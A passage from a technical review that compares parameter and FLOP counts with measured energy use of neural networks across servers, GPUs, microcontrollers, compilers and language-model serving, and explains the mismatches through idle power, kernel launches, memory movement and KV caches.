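In *Measuring the Energy Consumption and Efficiency of Deep Neural Networks*, Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger experiment on servers. Their dataset, BUTTER-E, records the energy used to train fully connected networks on a supercomputer at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. They used 13 training datasets and varied the network's size from 2⁵ (32) to 2²⁵ (about 34 million) parameters, its depth from two to 20 layers, and its shape, for example with layers of equal width or layers that taper towards the output. Each run had a server to itself, with two 18-core Intel processors and, for the GPU runs, two Nvidia V100s. They give the dataset's size as 63,527 runs, but their description of the filtering starts with 41,129 runs and ends with 40,223.

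A power meter built into each server took a reading once a minute. The readings therefore cover the whole server but not the building's cooling. Servers with more memory and larger disks draw more power even when idle. Among the CPU machines, the difference was as much as 168 watts, which adds 605 kilojoules an hour to identical work. Tripp and colleagues subtracted these differences but left in the idle power of a basic server. To compare networks, they also subtracted the energy used to start up and shut down a run.

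Energy rose in proportion to the number of training examples, but not in proportion to parameters or FLOPs. On the GPU servers, the energy per example hardly increased until a network reached about a million (2²⁰) parameters, then grew almost linearly. Below that size, one network could be thousands of times larger than another and use about the same energy. On the CPU servers, energy rose from the smallest networks onward, slowly at first and then faster, and its growth became linear at about the same size. The curves for FLOPs look much the same, because a fully connected network uses each weight once per example.

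Tripp and colleagues explain the bend by cache size. A cache is a small, fast memory for recently used data, and fetching data that does not fit in it takes more energy. At four bytes per parameter, a network of 2²⁰ parameters takes up 4 MiB (a MiB is about a million bytes). The largest cache on a V100 holds 6 MiB, and the next network they tested needs 8 MiB. The backward pass of training also needs a gradient for every parameter (the parameter's calculated effect on the error), so parameters and gradients together already overflow the cache at 2²⁰ parameters. Because each network was twice the size of the last, they could not tell from the experiment whether this overflow matters more than that of the parameters alone.

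They then fitted a formula with a term for each influence:

energy of one pass = fixed cost + cost per operation × operations + cost per layer × layers + cost of memory access

The last term adds up the energy used to access four groups of data: the parameters, the data for the backward pass, the values passed between layers and the training examples. Each group has an energy per access and an energy per byte, which depend on the nearest memory large enough to hold it. The fitted formula was off by an average of 2.74% from the measured energy for GPU runs and 20.2% for CPU runs. Tripp and colleagues concluded from it that the number of operations "plays only a minor role" in the energy use of these networks. The coefficients are hard to reuse, because the printed fixed energy for one pass on a CPU server is 1,460 joules, while a whole batch of 256 examples typically took about 1.6 joules.

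Idle hardware probably accounts for more of the flat stretch than the cache does. At the GPU median of 9.47 millijoules per example, a batch of 256 uses 2.4 joules, which an idle GPU server uses in 6.5 milliseconds. Training a million-parameter network on that batch takes about 1.6 billion FLOPs, which a V100 at peak speed could perform in a tenth of a millisecond. A fixed amount of energy per batch plus an amount proportional to network size would also produce a curve that is flat at first and then rises, whether or not a cache overflows. The CPU results support the cache explanation better, since the fitted energy per access rose at every step away from the core. But the CPUs' caches hold about 260,000 parameters per core and 6.5 million per processor, and neither limit coincides with the start of the linear stretch.

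Larger networks learn more from each example, so they need fewer passes through the data to reach a given accuracy. On the flat stretch, those passes use hardly any extra energy, so a larger network can take less energy to train. Tripp and colleagues compared the FLOPs and the energy needed to reach the same error on test data. The network that needed the least energy was usually much larger than the one that needed the fewest FLOPs, and it was nearly always within a factor of two of the size at which one of the groups of data became too big for a cache.

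### Depth at a fixed parameter count

BUTTER-E also separates the effect of depth from that of size, because it repeats the same parameter counts at each depth. On CPUs, 20-layer networks used a median of 9.94 millijoules per training example, and two-layer networks used 3.02. Neither parameter counts nor operation counts predict this threefold difference, since fully connected networks with equal parameters also perform nearly equal numbers of operations. The result matches what Dehghani and colleagues found when they timed deep and wide vision transformers, but BUTTER-E metered energy instead of time.

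Each extra layer adds a round of calls to the software library and another set of values to store and read back. Tripp and colleagues suggest that both contribute to the energy difference, but do not separate their effects. The difference averages 0.38 millijoules for each of the 18 extra layers. They give 3.865 in their text, which does not fit the two medians.

### Layers, stride and pooling

*Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* reports that running time and energy grow linearly with depth for inference with networks of one to 30 layers. This need not contradict BUTTER-E, whose networks are much smaller. Each full hidden layer in the newer experiment has 7,840 inputs and 7,840 outputs, or about 61 million weights, more than the largest whole network in BUTTER-E. Adding such a layer adds a large and nearly constant amount of arithmetic and data movement,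 so running time and energy rise in step with the counts of operations and parameters.

The next experiment changed the stride, the number of pixels a filter moves between positions. The network had ten convolutional layers with 256 filters each and took images of 28 by 28 pixels. The first layer applies its filters at 196 positions with a stride of two, but at only 16 with a stride of seven. Because the filters themselves do not change, the parameter count stayed constant as the stride went from two to seven, while FLOPs, running time and energy all fell. This result is the study's reason for rejecting parameter count as a guide to energy use.

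Parameter and FLOP counts were much worse guides to energy use in a search through 200 small convolutional networks for classifying 32-by-32-pixel images, run on an A100 GPU. The correlation with energy was −0.12 for parameters, 0.26 for FLOPs and 0.79 for running time. The study attributes the parameter result to pooling, which reduces the work by shrinking the feature maps without removing filters. It suggests that the FLOP correlation was weak because the smaller networks left much of the GPU unused.

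One of the search's best networks does 141 times as much arithmetic as another but uses only 8% more energy per image. The larger network has four layers, performs 85.6 million MACs and classified 20.12 images per joule. The smaller has a single layer of 16 filters, which works out at 0.6 million MACs, and classified 21.75 images per joule. A formula that assigns 4.6 picojoules to each MAC gives 0.39 millijoules per image for the larger network, but the measured figure is about 50 millijoules, or 126 times as much.

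The low correlations probably overstate how weak the link is in general. An optimiser searching for accurate, efficient networks picked 160 of the 200 candidates, and a narrower range of energies tends to lower the correlation. The energy figures come from CodeCarbon, a program that reads the sensors of the GPU and, on this machine, the CPU, but assumes that memory draws a fixed number of watts, so its figure for memory energy is proportional to running time. Neither the choice of candidates nor the memory estimate could explain a 126-fold error. The study concludes that FLOPs can be an unreliable guide to the energy use of convolutional networks and that developers should measure and publish energy figures.

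### Choosing the hardware

The same network can also use very different amounts of energy on chips meant for the same job. In *Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power µNPUs*, Millar, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured microcontrollers with built-in neural-network accelerators and some without. Two of their image classifiers, ResidualNet and SimpleNet, perform 37.8 and 38.0 million MACs. The table converts their results into energy per image.

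| Chip | ResidualNet (mJ) | SimpleNet (mJ) |
|---|---|---|
| NXP MCXN947 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Analog Devices MAX78000 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Himax WE2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| GreenWaves GAP8 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| STM32H7A3, no accelerator | about 17 | about 14 |

On the NXP chip, the two networks use nearly equal energy, in line with their operation counts. On the MAX78000, ResidualNet uses almost twice as much as SimpleNet. That chip spends most of its time loading weights and inputs into the accelerator's memory, where ResidualNet takes up 373 kB and SimpleNet 163 kB. Network size is therefore a better guide to energy use on this chip than operation count. A device that kept the weights loaded between images could avoid much of the difference.

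Peak speed did not predict which chip would use less energy. The Himax accelerator peaks at 512 billion operations per second and the NXP accelerator at 4.8 billion, yet the NXP chip used less than half the energy on both networks. Banbury and colleagues found that the smaller of their two microcontrollers used less energy to run the same network, although it took about twice as long.

Larger machines follow a similar pattern. In BUTTER-E, the CPU servers used a median of 6.16 millijoules per training example and the GPU servers 9.47, though the GPU servers used less energy than the CPU servers on deep networks. In *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*, a laptop without a separate GPU produced more text per joule than the GPU machines when running language models of up to 4 billion parameters, one request at a time. The GPUs overtook it at 8 billion parameters,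 the first size to occupy one of them fully. With 831 requests in a batch instead of one, the 4-billion-parameter model produced 38 times as much text per joule on a server GPU, which put that GPU ahead of the laptop.

Errors as large as the 126-fold one are weak evidence about large models. They arise when a network is too small to occupy the machine, so idle power and start-up work account for far more energy than the arithmetic. Experiments on small networks also leave out uses of energy that matter in large ones. A microcontroller has no external memory to read, and even the largest network in BUTTER-E takes up only 134 megabytes, less than 1% of a V100's memory. None of these experiments spread one model over hundreds of chips, where sending data between chips also uses energy.

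## Over 1,200 image classifiers on graphics processors

Two large studies of image classifiers on GPUs seem to contradict each other. Henderson and colleagues found almost no relation between a classifier's FLOPs and its energy use, but Yang, Adámek and Armour (2024), in *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy*, found a strong one. Both studies measured inference, and they differ mainly in how many images the GPU processed at once.

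### Two measurements of the same relation

Henderson and colleagues tested nine families of classifiers from the public collection of PyTorch, a neural network framework. The families included AlexNet, SqueezeNet, MobileNet-V2 and VGG, a plain stack of convolutions that comes in versions of 11 to 19 layers. They ran each network 50,000 times on a single image and repeated the experiment four times. Across all the networks, FLOPs explained 8.3% of the variation in energy (R² = 0.083) and parameters explained 0.2%. Among the versions of VGG alone, FLOPs explained 99.9%.

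Yang, Adámek and Armour measured the energy use of 1,200 models on Nvidia's A100 and H100 GPUs. They reported correlations. With only one predictor, squaring the correlation gives R², so their results can be compared with those of Henderson and colleagues.

| | Henderson and colleagues | Yang, Adámek and Armour |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine families | 1,200 models |
| Images processed together | One | The best batch size for each model |
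| Correlation of parameters with energy | −0.05 | 0.66 |
| Correlation of FLOPs with energy | 0.29 (1.00 within VGG) | 0.87 |
| Correlation of activations with energy | Not reported | 0.90 |

The last row counts the intermediate values that a network's layers produce. This count predicts energy use slightly better than FLOPs do and much better than parameters. This ranking is consistent with the MIT group's estimate that GoogLeNet uses far more energy to move feature maps than to move weights.

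The correlations for the 1,200 models come from the 2024 preprint. The later conference version, *The Hidden Joules* (Yang and Armour, 2025), also covers 1,200 models. Yang and Armour call their evaluation the largest of its kind, and their main conclusion is that accuracy improves less and less as energy use grows.

Yang, Adámek and Armour criticise the earlier experiment for using a batch size of one, which leaves much of a GPU unused. Energy use then depends heavily on how long the GPU is on but waiting, which a FLOP count doesn't measure. Running each network at its best batch size keeps the GPU much busier, so more of the energy goes into arithmetic and the data movement it requires.

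The range of models probably contributes to the disagreement too, because a wider range tends to raise a correlation even if the individual predictions are no better. The 1,200 models span about four orders of magnitude in operations. Henderson and colleagues' sample spans something like two, since it includes both the VGG and MobileNet families, and VGG-16 performs about 53 times as many operations as MobileNet-V2.

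The right batch size depends on the purpose. A company sorting a stored archive of photographs can choose whatever batch size uses the least energy. A camera that has to respond to each picture as it arrives may have to process them one at a time, so the weak correlation is the more relevant result for that use.

### Why a single image leaves a GPU waiting

The software framework that runs a network works on the computer's main processor and sends the GPU a series of small programs called kernels, often one or more for each layer. Preparing and sending a kernel takes a roughly fixed time. This causes little delay with a large batch, because the GPU is still busy with one kernel while the main processor prepares the next, but with a single image the GPU may finish each kernel before the next one arrives and have to wait.

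Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Framework Tax*, measured this effect on running time. They ran BERT, a language model that reads a passage of text all at once, with PyTorch on an Nvidia RTX 8000 GPU, then increased the work in three ways.

| Input and model | Time per run (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| One passage of 128 tokens | 13.6 |
| Four passages of 128 tokens | 13.4 |
| One passage of 512 tokens | 13.4 |
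| One passage of 128 tokens, layers twice as wide | 13.4 |

Each change multiplies the operations by about four or more, but none increases the running time. Fernandez and colleagues call a model in this state framework-bound. Its running time depends on the number of kernels, so they recommend depth as a better guide than FLOPs. Once the kernels take longer to run than to prepare, the model becomes compute-bound and its running time starts to grow with the batch size.

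They warn that their findings on time may not apply to power. A GPU draws more power when calculating than when waiting, so four passages would probably take more energy than one, even in the same 13.4 milliseconds. But the increase should be much less than fourfold, because the GPU still uses a good deal of power while waiting. Metered energy on the servers in BUTTER-E followed the same pattern, hardly rising with network size until the networks were large enough to occupy the GPU.

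A network with fewer operations can even be slower. The Funnel Transformer, a relative of BERT, shortens the text as it passes through the layers, so it needs 42% fewer MACs than BERT. It trains 33% faster, but Fernandez and colleagues found that it was slower at inference because the steps that shorten the text add kernels.

The A100's peak speed is 2.75 times that of its predecessor, the V100, yet it took longer to run BERT on a single passage. The time needed to prepare kernels depends on the main processor and the framework, so a faster GPU finishes its work sooner and sits idle longer. An operation count may therefore predict energy less well on a new GPU than on an old one if the batch size stays small.

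This mechanism can explain both of Henderson and colleagues' results. The network families they tested differ greatly in depth and layer size. DenseNet, for example, has well over 100 layers with a modest amount of work in each, while AlexNet has eight. Parameter count correlated negatively with running time (−0.37), which makes sense if some of the networks with the most parameters have few layers and finish quickly.

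All versions of VGG use the same kind of layer, and each convolution is large enough to keep a GPU busy even with one image. Depth and FLOPs also rise together in this family, so a straight line would fit well whether the energy came from arithmetic or from a fixed amount per layer. The R² of 0.999 is good evidence that FLOPs rank the members of such a family correctly, but it doesn't show that arithmetic uses most of the energy.

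### Depthwise convolutions

Some layers run slowly on a GPU for reasons largely unrelated to launching kernels. One example is MobileNet's depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. They were slow for their MAC count on microcontrollers, and early measurements on larger machines showed a much bigger gap between MAC count and speed.

Henderson and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Qin and colleagues in which the 3 by 3 depthwise convolutions performed 3.06% of a MobileNet's multiply-adds but took 82.86% of its training time. So a multiply-add in those layers took, on average, about 150 times as long as one elsewhere in the network. At about the same time, users of TensorFlow, another framework, complained that replacing ordinary convolutions with depthwise ones had not given them the speed they expected.

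Low data reuse is part of the reason. In an ordinary 3 by 3 convolution with 64 filters, the chip can use a typical activation in 576 MACs after fetching it. In a depthwise convolution it can use the activation in only nine, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time while data is fetched. Fernandez and colleagues add that operations of this type often lack the highly optimised software and hardware support available for ordinary convolutions and matrix multiplications.

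The 83% is a share of time. The depthwise layers' share of the energy was probably smaller, though still far above 3%, because a chip draws less power when its arithmetic units are idle. Software for these layers has improved since 2018, but Nottebaum, Dunnhofer and Micheloni (2026) still found in *Beyond MACs* that MAC counts poorly predicted the execution times of common vision networks, especially on small edge devices. Large batches do not remove this mismatch between operations and time, which helps explain why the correlation between FLOPs and energy was only 0.87 even at the best batch sizes.

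### How far a single estimate can miss

The correlation of 0.87 covers the whole collection, in which the largest model is about 10,000 times the size of the smallest. Across a range that wide, almost any measure of size will separate the largest models from the smallest. Someone choosing between two classifiers is usually comparing models much closer in size, and the overall correlation doesn't show how well the measure separates those.

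The possible error for one model can be worked out under simple assumptions. Suppose the 0.87 is a correlation between the logarithms of FLOPs and energy. Suppose also that the energies are spread symmetrically around the middle of the range in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so that about 95% of the models lie within four orders. The spread that remains after fitting the best line is

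√(1 − 0.87²) ≈ 0.49 orders of magnitude

This corresponds to a typical error of a factor of 3.1. About a third of the models would use more than 3.1 times the predicted energy or less than 1/3.1 of it, and for about one in 20 the prediction would be off by a factor of more than nine. The same calculation gives factors of 2.7 for activations and 5.6 for parameters.

If the correlation is between the original figures instead of their logarithms, it is even less informative about small models, because the largest networks mostly determine its value. An estimate for a small network could be wrong by a factor of ten and hardly change the correlation.

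FLOPs are therefore useful for telling low-energy models from high-energy ones, but much less useful for choosing between two models when one performs twice as many operations as the other, because the typical error is larger than that difference.

*Computing Within Limits* (2024), by contrast, concluded that parameter counts can be used to estimate total energy accurately, based on software-based power measurements of several models and hardware configurations. Parameter counts can work well for similar models on the same machines, as FLOPs do within the VGG family. The comparison across 1,200 models is a stronger test of whether the relation holds in general, and its correlation of 0.66 suggests that estimates from parameter count alone would often have large errors.

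### The peak-speed formula against the meter

Yang, Adámek and Armour also tested the formula that estimates energy by dividing a model's FLOPs by the chip's peak speed and multiplying the result by the chip's thermal design power. Its estimates were too low by a factor of just over three on average and nearly 40 in the worst case. The average is a geometric mean, which suits ratios. For example, errors of two times and eight times average to four times.

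The formula's error has two parts. If a GPU runs at a certain utilisation, the true running time is the formula's time divided by that utilisation. The true energy is this longer time multiplied by the average power, which may be lower than the TDP. For the energy of the GPU itself, this gives

metered energy ÷ estimated energy = (average power ÷ TDP) ÷ utilisation

If a GPU draws 80% of its TDP on average, an estimate that is too low by a factor of 3.1 implies a utilisation of about 26%, and one too low by a factor of 40 implies 2%. The lower power offsets some of the error in the time, but far from all of it.

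Henderson and colleagues mention a figure of 33% utilisation from an earlier estimate of training compute. Correcting for it would triple every energy estimate and remove most of the typical error. But because the correction is the same for every model, it would not account for the differences between them. A network that uses 40 times its uncorrected estimate would still use about 13 times its corrected one.

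This matters most when someone uses the formula to compare designs. Suppose network A needs half as many FLOPs as network B, so its estimated energy use is also half. If the estimate for A is too low by a factor of ten and the one for B by a factor of three, A uses about 1.7 times as much energy as B. Tripling both estimates would still make A look more efficient.

Generative models can also have low utilisation. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 of them in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 GPUs in *Where Do the Joules Go?* They found that differences in GPU utilisation can lead to three- to fivefold differences in energy. Utilisation can't be calculated from operation counts, so anyone using the formula has to measure it or guess.

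### The same networks with different software

Yang, Adámek and Armour then ran the same networks with different software. Switching from PyTorch to TensorRT, Nvidia's software for optimising trained networks, cut energy use by a factor of 3.89 on the A100 and 4.02 on the H100. A count based on the network's design would be the same before and after the switch.

In its usual mode, PyTorch runs each operation as soon as it reaches it in the program. This is called eager execution, and researchers like it because they can inspect or alter any step. TensorRT instead examines the whole network in advance and compiles it, which means that it turns the network into a program adapted to a particular GPU. A compiler can save energy in several ways:

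- **Fused operations:** it combines neighbouring steps into one kernel, so that the GPU can finish working on a value before writing it to memory.
- **Less launch overhead:** fewer kernels mean less preparation by the main processor and less waiting by the GPU.
- **Less arithmetic:** it can work out constants in advance and remove calculations whose results the network doesn't need.
- **Better kernels:** it can choose versions that suit the GPU and the size of each layer.

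The first convolution of ResNet-50 shows how much fusion can matter. It applies 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels to a colour image, which takes 118 million MACs, and produces about 803,000 output values. The next two steps rescale those values and replace the negative ones with zero. Run as separate kernels, the three steps write the values to memory three times and read them back twice, while a fused kernel writes them only once.

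The figures Karfakis and colleagues list for the A100 give a rough estimate of the energy. At 1.4 picojoules per 16-bit MAC, the convolution's arithmetic takes 0.17 millijoules. Moving all the output values to or from external memory once also takes 0.17 millijoules, at 210 picojoules per value and assuming that a write takes as much energy as a read.

| Energy per image (millijoules) | Separate kernels | One fused kernel |
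|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic of the convolution | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Moving the output values | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.01 | 0.34 |

Fusion cuts this part of the energy to a third but removes almost none of the arithmetic. The estimate leaves out the weights, the input image and the power the GPU draws regardless of its work. It also assumes a batch too large for the GPU's cache. The output for a single image is only 1.6 megabytes and could stay in the cache, where reading and writing it would use less energy.

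For small batches, reducing launch overhead is probably more important. Fernandez and colleagues compared PyTorch with ONNX Runtime, another program that compiles a network in advance. With one input at a time in 16-bit precision, ONNX Runtime gave an average speedup of 71%. Above a batch size of 16, the frameworks differed little in running time. This comparison also measured time rather than energy, and it did not include TensorRT, but it suggests that at each model's best batch size, most of a compiler's saving should come from fewer memory accesses and better kernels.

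A compiler can also use a lower precision than the original program. This reduces data movement and may let the GPU use faster circuits, but it is a different kind of saving because it changes the numbers the network calculates with. *Metrics and evaluations for computational and sustainable AI efficiency* (2025) describes a way to separate these influences. The method runs identical networks in PyTorch, TensorRT and ONNX Runtime at three precisions, on hardware ranging from data-centre GPUs to ordinary processors, and requires matching accuracy.

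The fourfold saving is an average for these image classifiers, and compiled software does not always use less energy. Alizadeh and Castor (2024), in a paper also titled *Green AI*, measured ResNet, MobileNet and BERT in PyTorch, TensorFlow and MXNet, and in ONNX with and without TensorRT. Del Rey, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023) report in *How to use model architecture and training environment* that no software was clearly best in that comparison. Which software uses the least energy depends on the model and the batch size.

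### Training five classifiers on two machines

Operation counts should predict energy use better for training than for inference on a single image, because training usually processes images in batches and the backward pass gives the GPU more work per layer. Del Rey, Cruz and colleagues (2027) tested this with five image classifiers in *Estimating Deep Learning energy consumption based on model architecture and training environment*, published online in May 2026. They trained each classifier 30 times on a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 3070 and 30 times on a server with the more powerful RTX 3090.

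The networks learned to detect whether a chessboard square was empty. All five started with weights from earlier training. The researchers first trained only a new set of final layers, then the whole network. They read the GPU's power once a second and added an estimate for memory, but left out the main processor.

Ranking the five networks by FLOPs gave the right order for energy per image on the desktop, but not on the server. The next table combines the networks' sizes with the server results from the 2023 preprint, which gives energy in joules. The FLOPs are for one forward pass on an image of 128 by 128 pixels. The last column gives the share of time the GPU was doing any work.

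| Network | FLOPs (billions) | Parameters (millions) | Training energy per image (J) | GPU active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.20 | 2.9 | 0.14 | 23% |
| NASNet Mobile | 0.37 | 4.8 | 0.34 | Under 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.53 | 26.2 | about 0.28 | 78% |
| Xception | 2.96 | 23.0 | 0.34 | 60% |
| VGG-16 | 10.53 | 14.7 | 0.39 | 90% |

Xception needs eight times as many FLOPs as NASNet Mobile but used practically the same energy on the server. ResNet-50 used less energy than NASNet Mobile despite needing nearly seven times as many FLOPs. Parameter counts are an even worse guide, since VGG-16 used the most energy though it has only about half as many parameters as ResNet-50.

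The preprint reports a strong rank correlation between FLOPs and energy (0.70 to 0.89), but no linear relation. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so it can be high even when differences in FLOPs are not proportional to differences in energy. VGG-16 performs 53 times as many operations as MobileNet-V2, but it used about five times as much energy on the desktop and 2.8 times as much on the server. Estimating VGG-16's energy on the server by scaling up MobileNet-V2's measured energy in proportion to FLOPs would therefore give a figure 19 times too high.

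Unused capacity accounts for much of this. VGG-16 kept the server's GPU busiest and was the only network that did not use more energy on the server than on the desktop. NASNet Mobile took longer per image than VGG-16 but left the GPU inactive over half the time, which is consistent with the GPU often waiting for its next kernel. The preprint also reports training MobileNet-V2 on an old GTX 750 Ti, a much slower GPU with 2 gigabytes of memory. That GPU was active 94% of the time and used 32% less energy per image than the server.

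Even within one network, energy did not rise in proportion to the number of operations. Del Rey, Cruz and colleagues trained Inception-V3, another classifier, on images of different sizes. Enlarging the images from 75 to 224 pixels a side gives about nine times as many pixels, and a convolutional network's operations grow roughly in proportion, but energy per image rose only about fourfold. FLOPs would still have ranked the settings well, because image size explained 94.7% of the variation in energy in this experiment, compared with 3.4% for batch size.

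When del Rey and colleagues multiplied a GPU's TDP by the measured training time, they tended to overestimate its energy use, because the GPUs usually drew less than their rated power. The peak-speed formula uses the same power figure but underestimates energy use on average, so it must underestimate the running time. Replacing the theoretical time with a measured one makes the estimate independent of the operation count.

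## Serving a language model: why equal operation counts cost different energy

An image classifier runs its network once per image, but a language model runs its network again for almost every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Reading a token and writing one take about the same number of operations, but writing can take over a hundred times as long on the same GPU.

### Prefill and decode

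The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, in a phase called prefill. It then produces the reply in a second phase, called decode, one token at a time because each token depends on those before it.

Every layer of the model includes a step called attention, in which a token draws on information from earlier tokens. The layer computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. It compares the newest token with the keys of all the earlier ones to work out how relevant each is, then adds up their values, weighted by relevance. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recalculating them. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the GPU has to reread the cache for every new token.

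A dense model uses each weight in one MAC per token, so it needs about two FLOPs per parameter per token in both phases. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) timed the phases separately in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*. Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model with about 32 billion parameters, processed a 4,096-token prompt in 1.24 seconds on one A100, or 0.3 milliseconds per token. Generating a single reply took about 45 milliseconds per token, 150 times as long.

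The researchers also measured the GPU's energy use, subtracting its idle power. With a 256-token reply, lengthening the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens multiplied the operations by more than eight, but total energy stayed within 2% of 440 joules. That probably understates the energy used to process the longer prompt. The peak-speed formula gives about 37 joules for it, assuming a model with 7 billion parameters, which would fit the 440 joules. The researchers read the power every 100 milliseconds, roughly as long as the GPU takes to process such a prompt, so they could have missed part of that energy. Even so, 37 joules would raise the total by only 8%.

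### Arithmetic intensity

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs per byte it moves from memory. In BF16, a weight takes up two bytes, and the GPU performs two FLOPs with it for each token it is processing. If it processes B tokens together, the intensity for the weights is therefore

2B FLOPs ÷ 2 bytes = B FLOPs per byte

Processing a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives an intensity of about 1,000, if we ignore the other data the GPU moves. Decoding for one user gives an intensity of one, because the GPU reads all the weights to produce a single token. Operators usually share that read among several users by generating their replies together, so each step produces one token for every request in the batch.

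A GPU's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth (the bytes it can read per second) gives a threshold in FLOPs per byte. A program that performs fewer FLOPs per byte than this is memory-bound, meaning that the arithmetic units wait for data. Prefill is usually above the threshold and decode below it. In the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights, Wang and colleagues measured about 95 FLOPs per byte in prefill and about 8 in decode.

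Parameter counts can predict decode energy well for the same reason. If most of the energy goes into reading weights, energy use should grow with the number of weights. Across the dense Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, it grew almost linearly (R² = 0.998). These models all came from one family and did the same work on the same GPU.

### One token from Qwen 3 32B

Qwen 3 32B is a dense model with 32.8 billion parameters, according to Alibaba's Qwen team. It therefore needs about 65.6 billion FLOPs per token.

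For Nvidia's B200 GPU, the peak speed needs some care. Nvidia lists 36,000 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 for a board of eight, with a memory bandwidth of 62 terabytes per second and up to 1,000 watts per GPU. One GPU's share of that speed is 4,500 trillion FLOP/s, but the rating assumes sparse weights, which contain a regular pattern of zeros that the chip can skip. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU* gives both ratings for a single GPU, and the one for ordinary weights is half as high, 2,250 trillion. The peak-speed formula then gives

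65.6 billion FLOPs ÷ 2,250 trillion FLOP/s = 29 millionths of a second

29 millionths of a second × 1,000 watts = 0.029 joules

Using the sparse rating by mistake would halve the estimate.

The model's files take up 65.5 gigabytes. At 7.7 terabytes per second, reading them once takes 8.5 milliseconds, about 290 times as long as the arithmetic for one token. A GPU serving a single user would therefore need at least 8.5 milliseconds per token. At the rated power, that comes to 8.5 joules, though a chip that mostly waits for memory draws less. With a batch of about 290 tokens, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic would take equally long.

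Chung and colleagues measured this model on one B200. Their study covers seven tasks, from conversation to video generation, and they ran the language models on vLLM, a program that many commercial services use. Once the server was full, they measured the GPU's energy use and divided it by the number of tokens produced. The conversation prompts came from a public chat site. The problem-solving task used graduate-level science questions, and the model wrote out long reasoning before answering them.

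| | Conversation, batch of 512 | Conversation, batch of 128 | Problem solving, batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply (tokens) | 627 | 627 | 7,035 |
| Peak-speed estimate (J per token) | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Measured energy (J per token) | 0.151 | 0.209 | 0.312 |
| Measured ÷ estimated | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.7 |

Each batch was the largest the server could use for that task, except in the middle column, which allows a comparison at equal batch size. A whole reply used 95 joules in conversation and 2,192 joules in problem solving, 23 times as much. The problem-solving reply had 11 times as many tokens, and each token used roughly twice as much energy.

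All the measured figures cover only the GPU. Nvidia rates a complete server with eight B200s at up to 14.3 kilowatts, of which the GPUs account for at most 8. The gap between the estimate and the electricity the whole server uses is therefore even larger.

### What two operations per parameter leaves out

The simple count leaves out the operations attention performs on earlier tokens. In Qwen 3 32B, each token in the cache adds about 2.1 million FLOPs to every new token. Over a reply of 7,035 tokens, the cache holds around 3,500 tokens on average, so attention adds 7.3 billion FLOPs per new token, or 11% of the simple count.

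The count per output token also leaves out the prompt, but the measured energy includes the prefill of each new request that replaces a finished one. A 200-token prompt adds about a third to the operations per output token when the reply is 627 tokens long, but 3% when it is 7,035 tokens long. With both corrections, conversation would need more operations per output token than problem solving, although it used less energy.

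The amount of data read from memory explains the difference much better. Each of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers caches eight keys and eight values per token, and each key or value consists of 128 two-byte numbers. That makes 262,144 bytes per token, or about 0.9 gigabytes for a cache of 3,500 tokens. Requests in a batch share the weights, but each needs its own cache, so a larger batch does not reduce the amount of cache data read per request.

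The next table shows estimates of how much data the GPU reads for each new token, assuming that replies are on average half finished and leaving out the prompts. The energy row also assumes that the GPU reads at full bandwidth and draws 1,000 watts.

| | Conversation, batch of 512 | Conversation, batch of 128 | Problem solving, batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights read per token (GB) | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
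| Cache read per token (GB) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Energy for reading both (J) | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Measured energy (J) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

In each case the measured energy is 0.12 or 0.13 joules higher than the estimate for reading. Data movement can therefore account for nearly all of the difference between the three cases, even though the operation count barely changes. The assumptions are rough, so the close agreement is partly luck. The remaining energy is over four times the peak-speed estimate, and it would have to cover arithmetic at realistic speeds, prefill and any time the GPU spends waiting for software.

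The cache also limits the batch size. The B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory, which leaves at most 114.5 gigabytes for the cache once the weights are loaded, enough for about 437,000 tokens. That gives each request in a batch of 512 about 850 tokens, which is plenty for most conversations, but half-finished reasoning averages close to 3,400 tokens, which fits only if the batch is cut to about 128. Long replies therefore raise the energy per token in two ways, by adding to the data that the GPU reads for each token and by reducing the number of requests that can share each read of the weights.

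### Longer contexts on an A100

In *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths*, Chkir, Danish and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the context, the text the model already has before it starts writing. They measured only decode, on one A100. Two of their four models, OPT-1.3B and Phi-3 Mini, use multi-head attention, where each head has its own keys and values. The other two, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, use grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, so the cache that stores them is smaller. Qwen 3 32B also uses grouped-query attention, with 64 heads sharing eight sets of keys and values.

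The table gives joules per generated token.

| Model | One request, 128 tokens of context | One request, 1,800 tokens | Batch of eight, 128 tokens | Batch of eight, 1,800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 1.58 | 1.88 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.86 | 4.25 | 0.59 | 1.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.67 | 3.78 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.93 | 4.32 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

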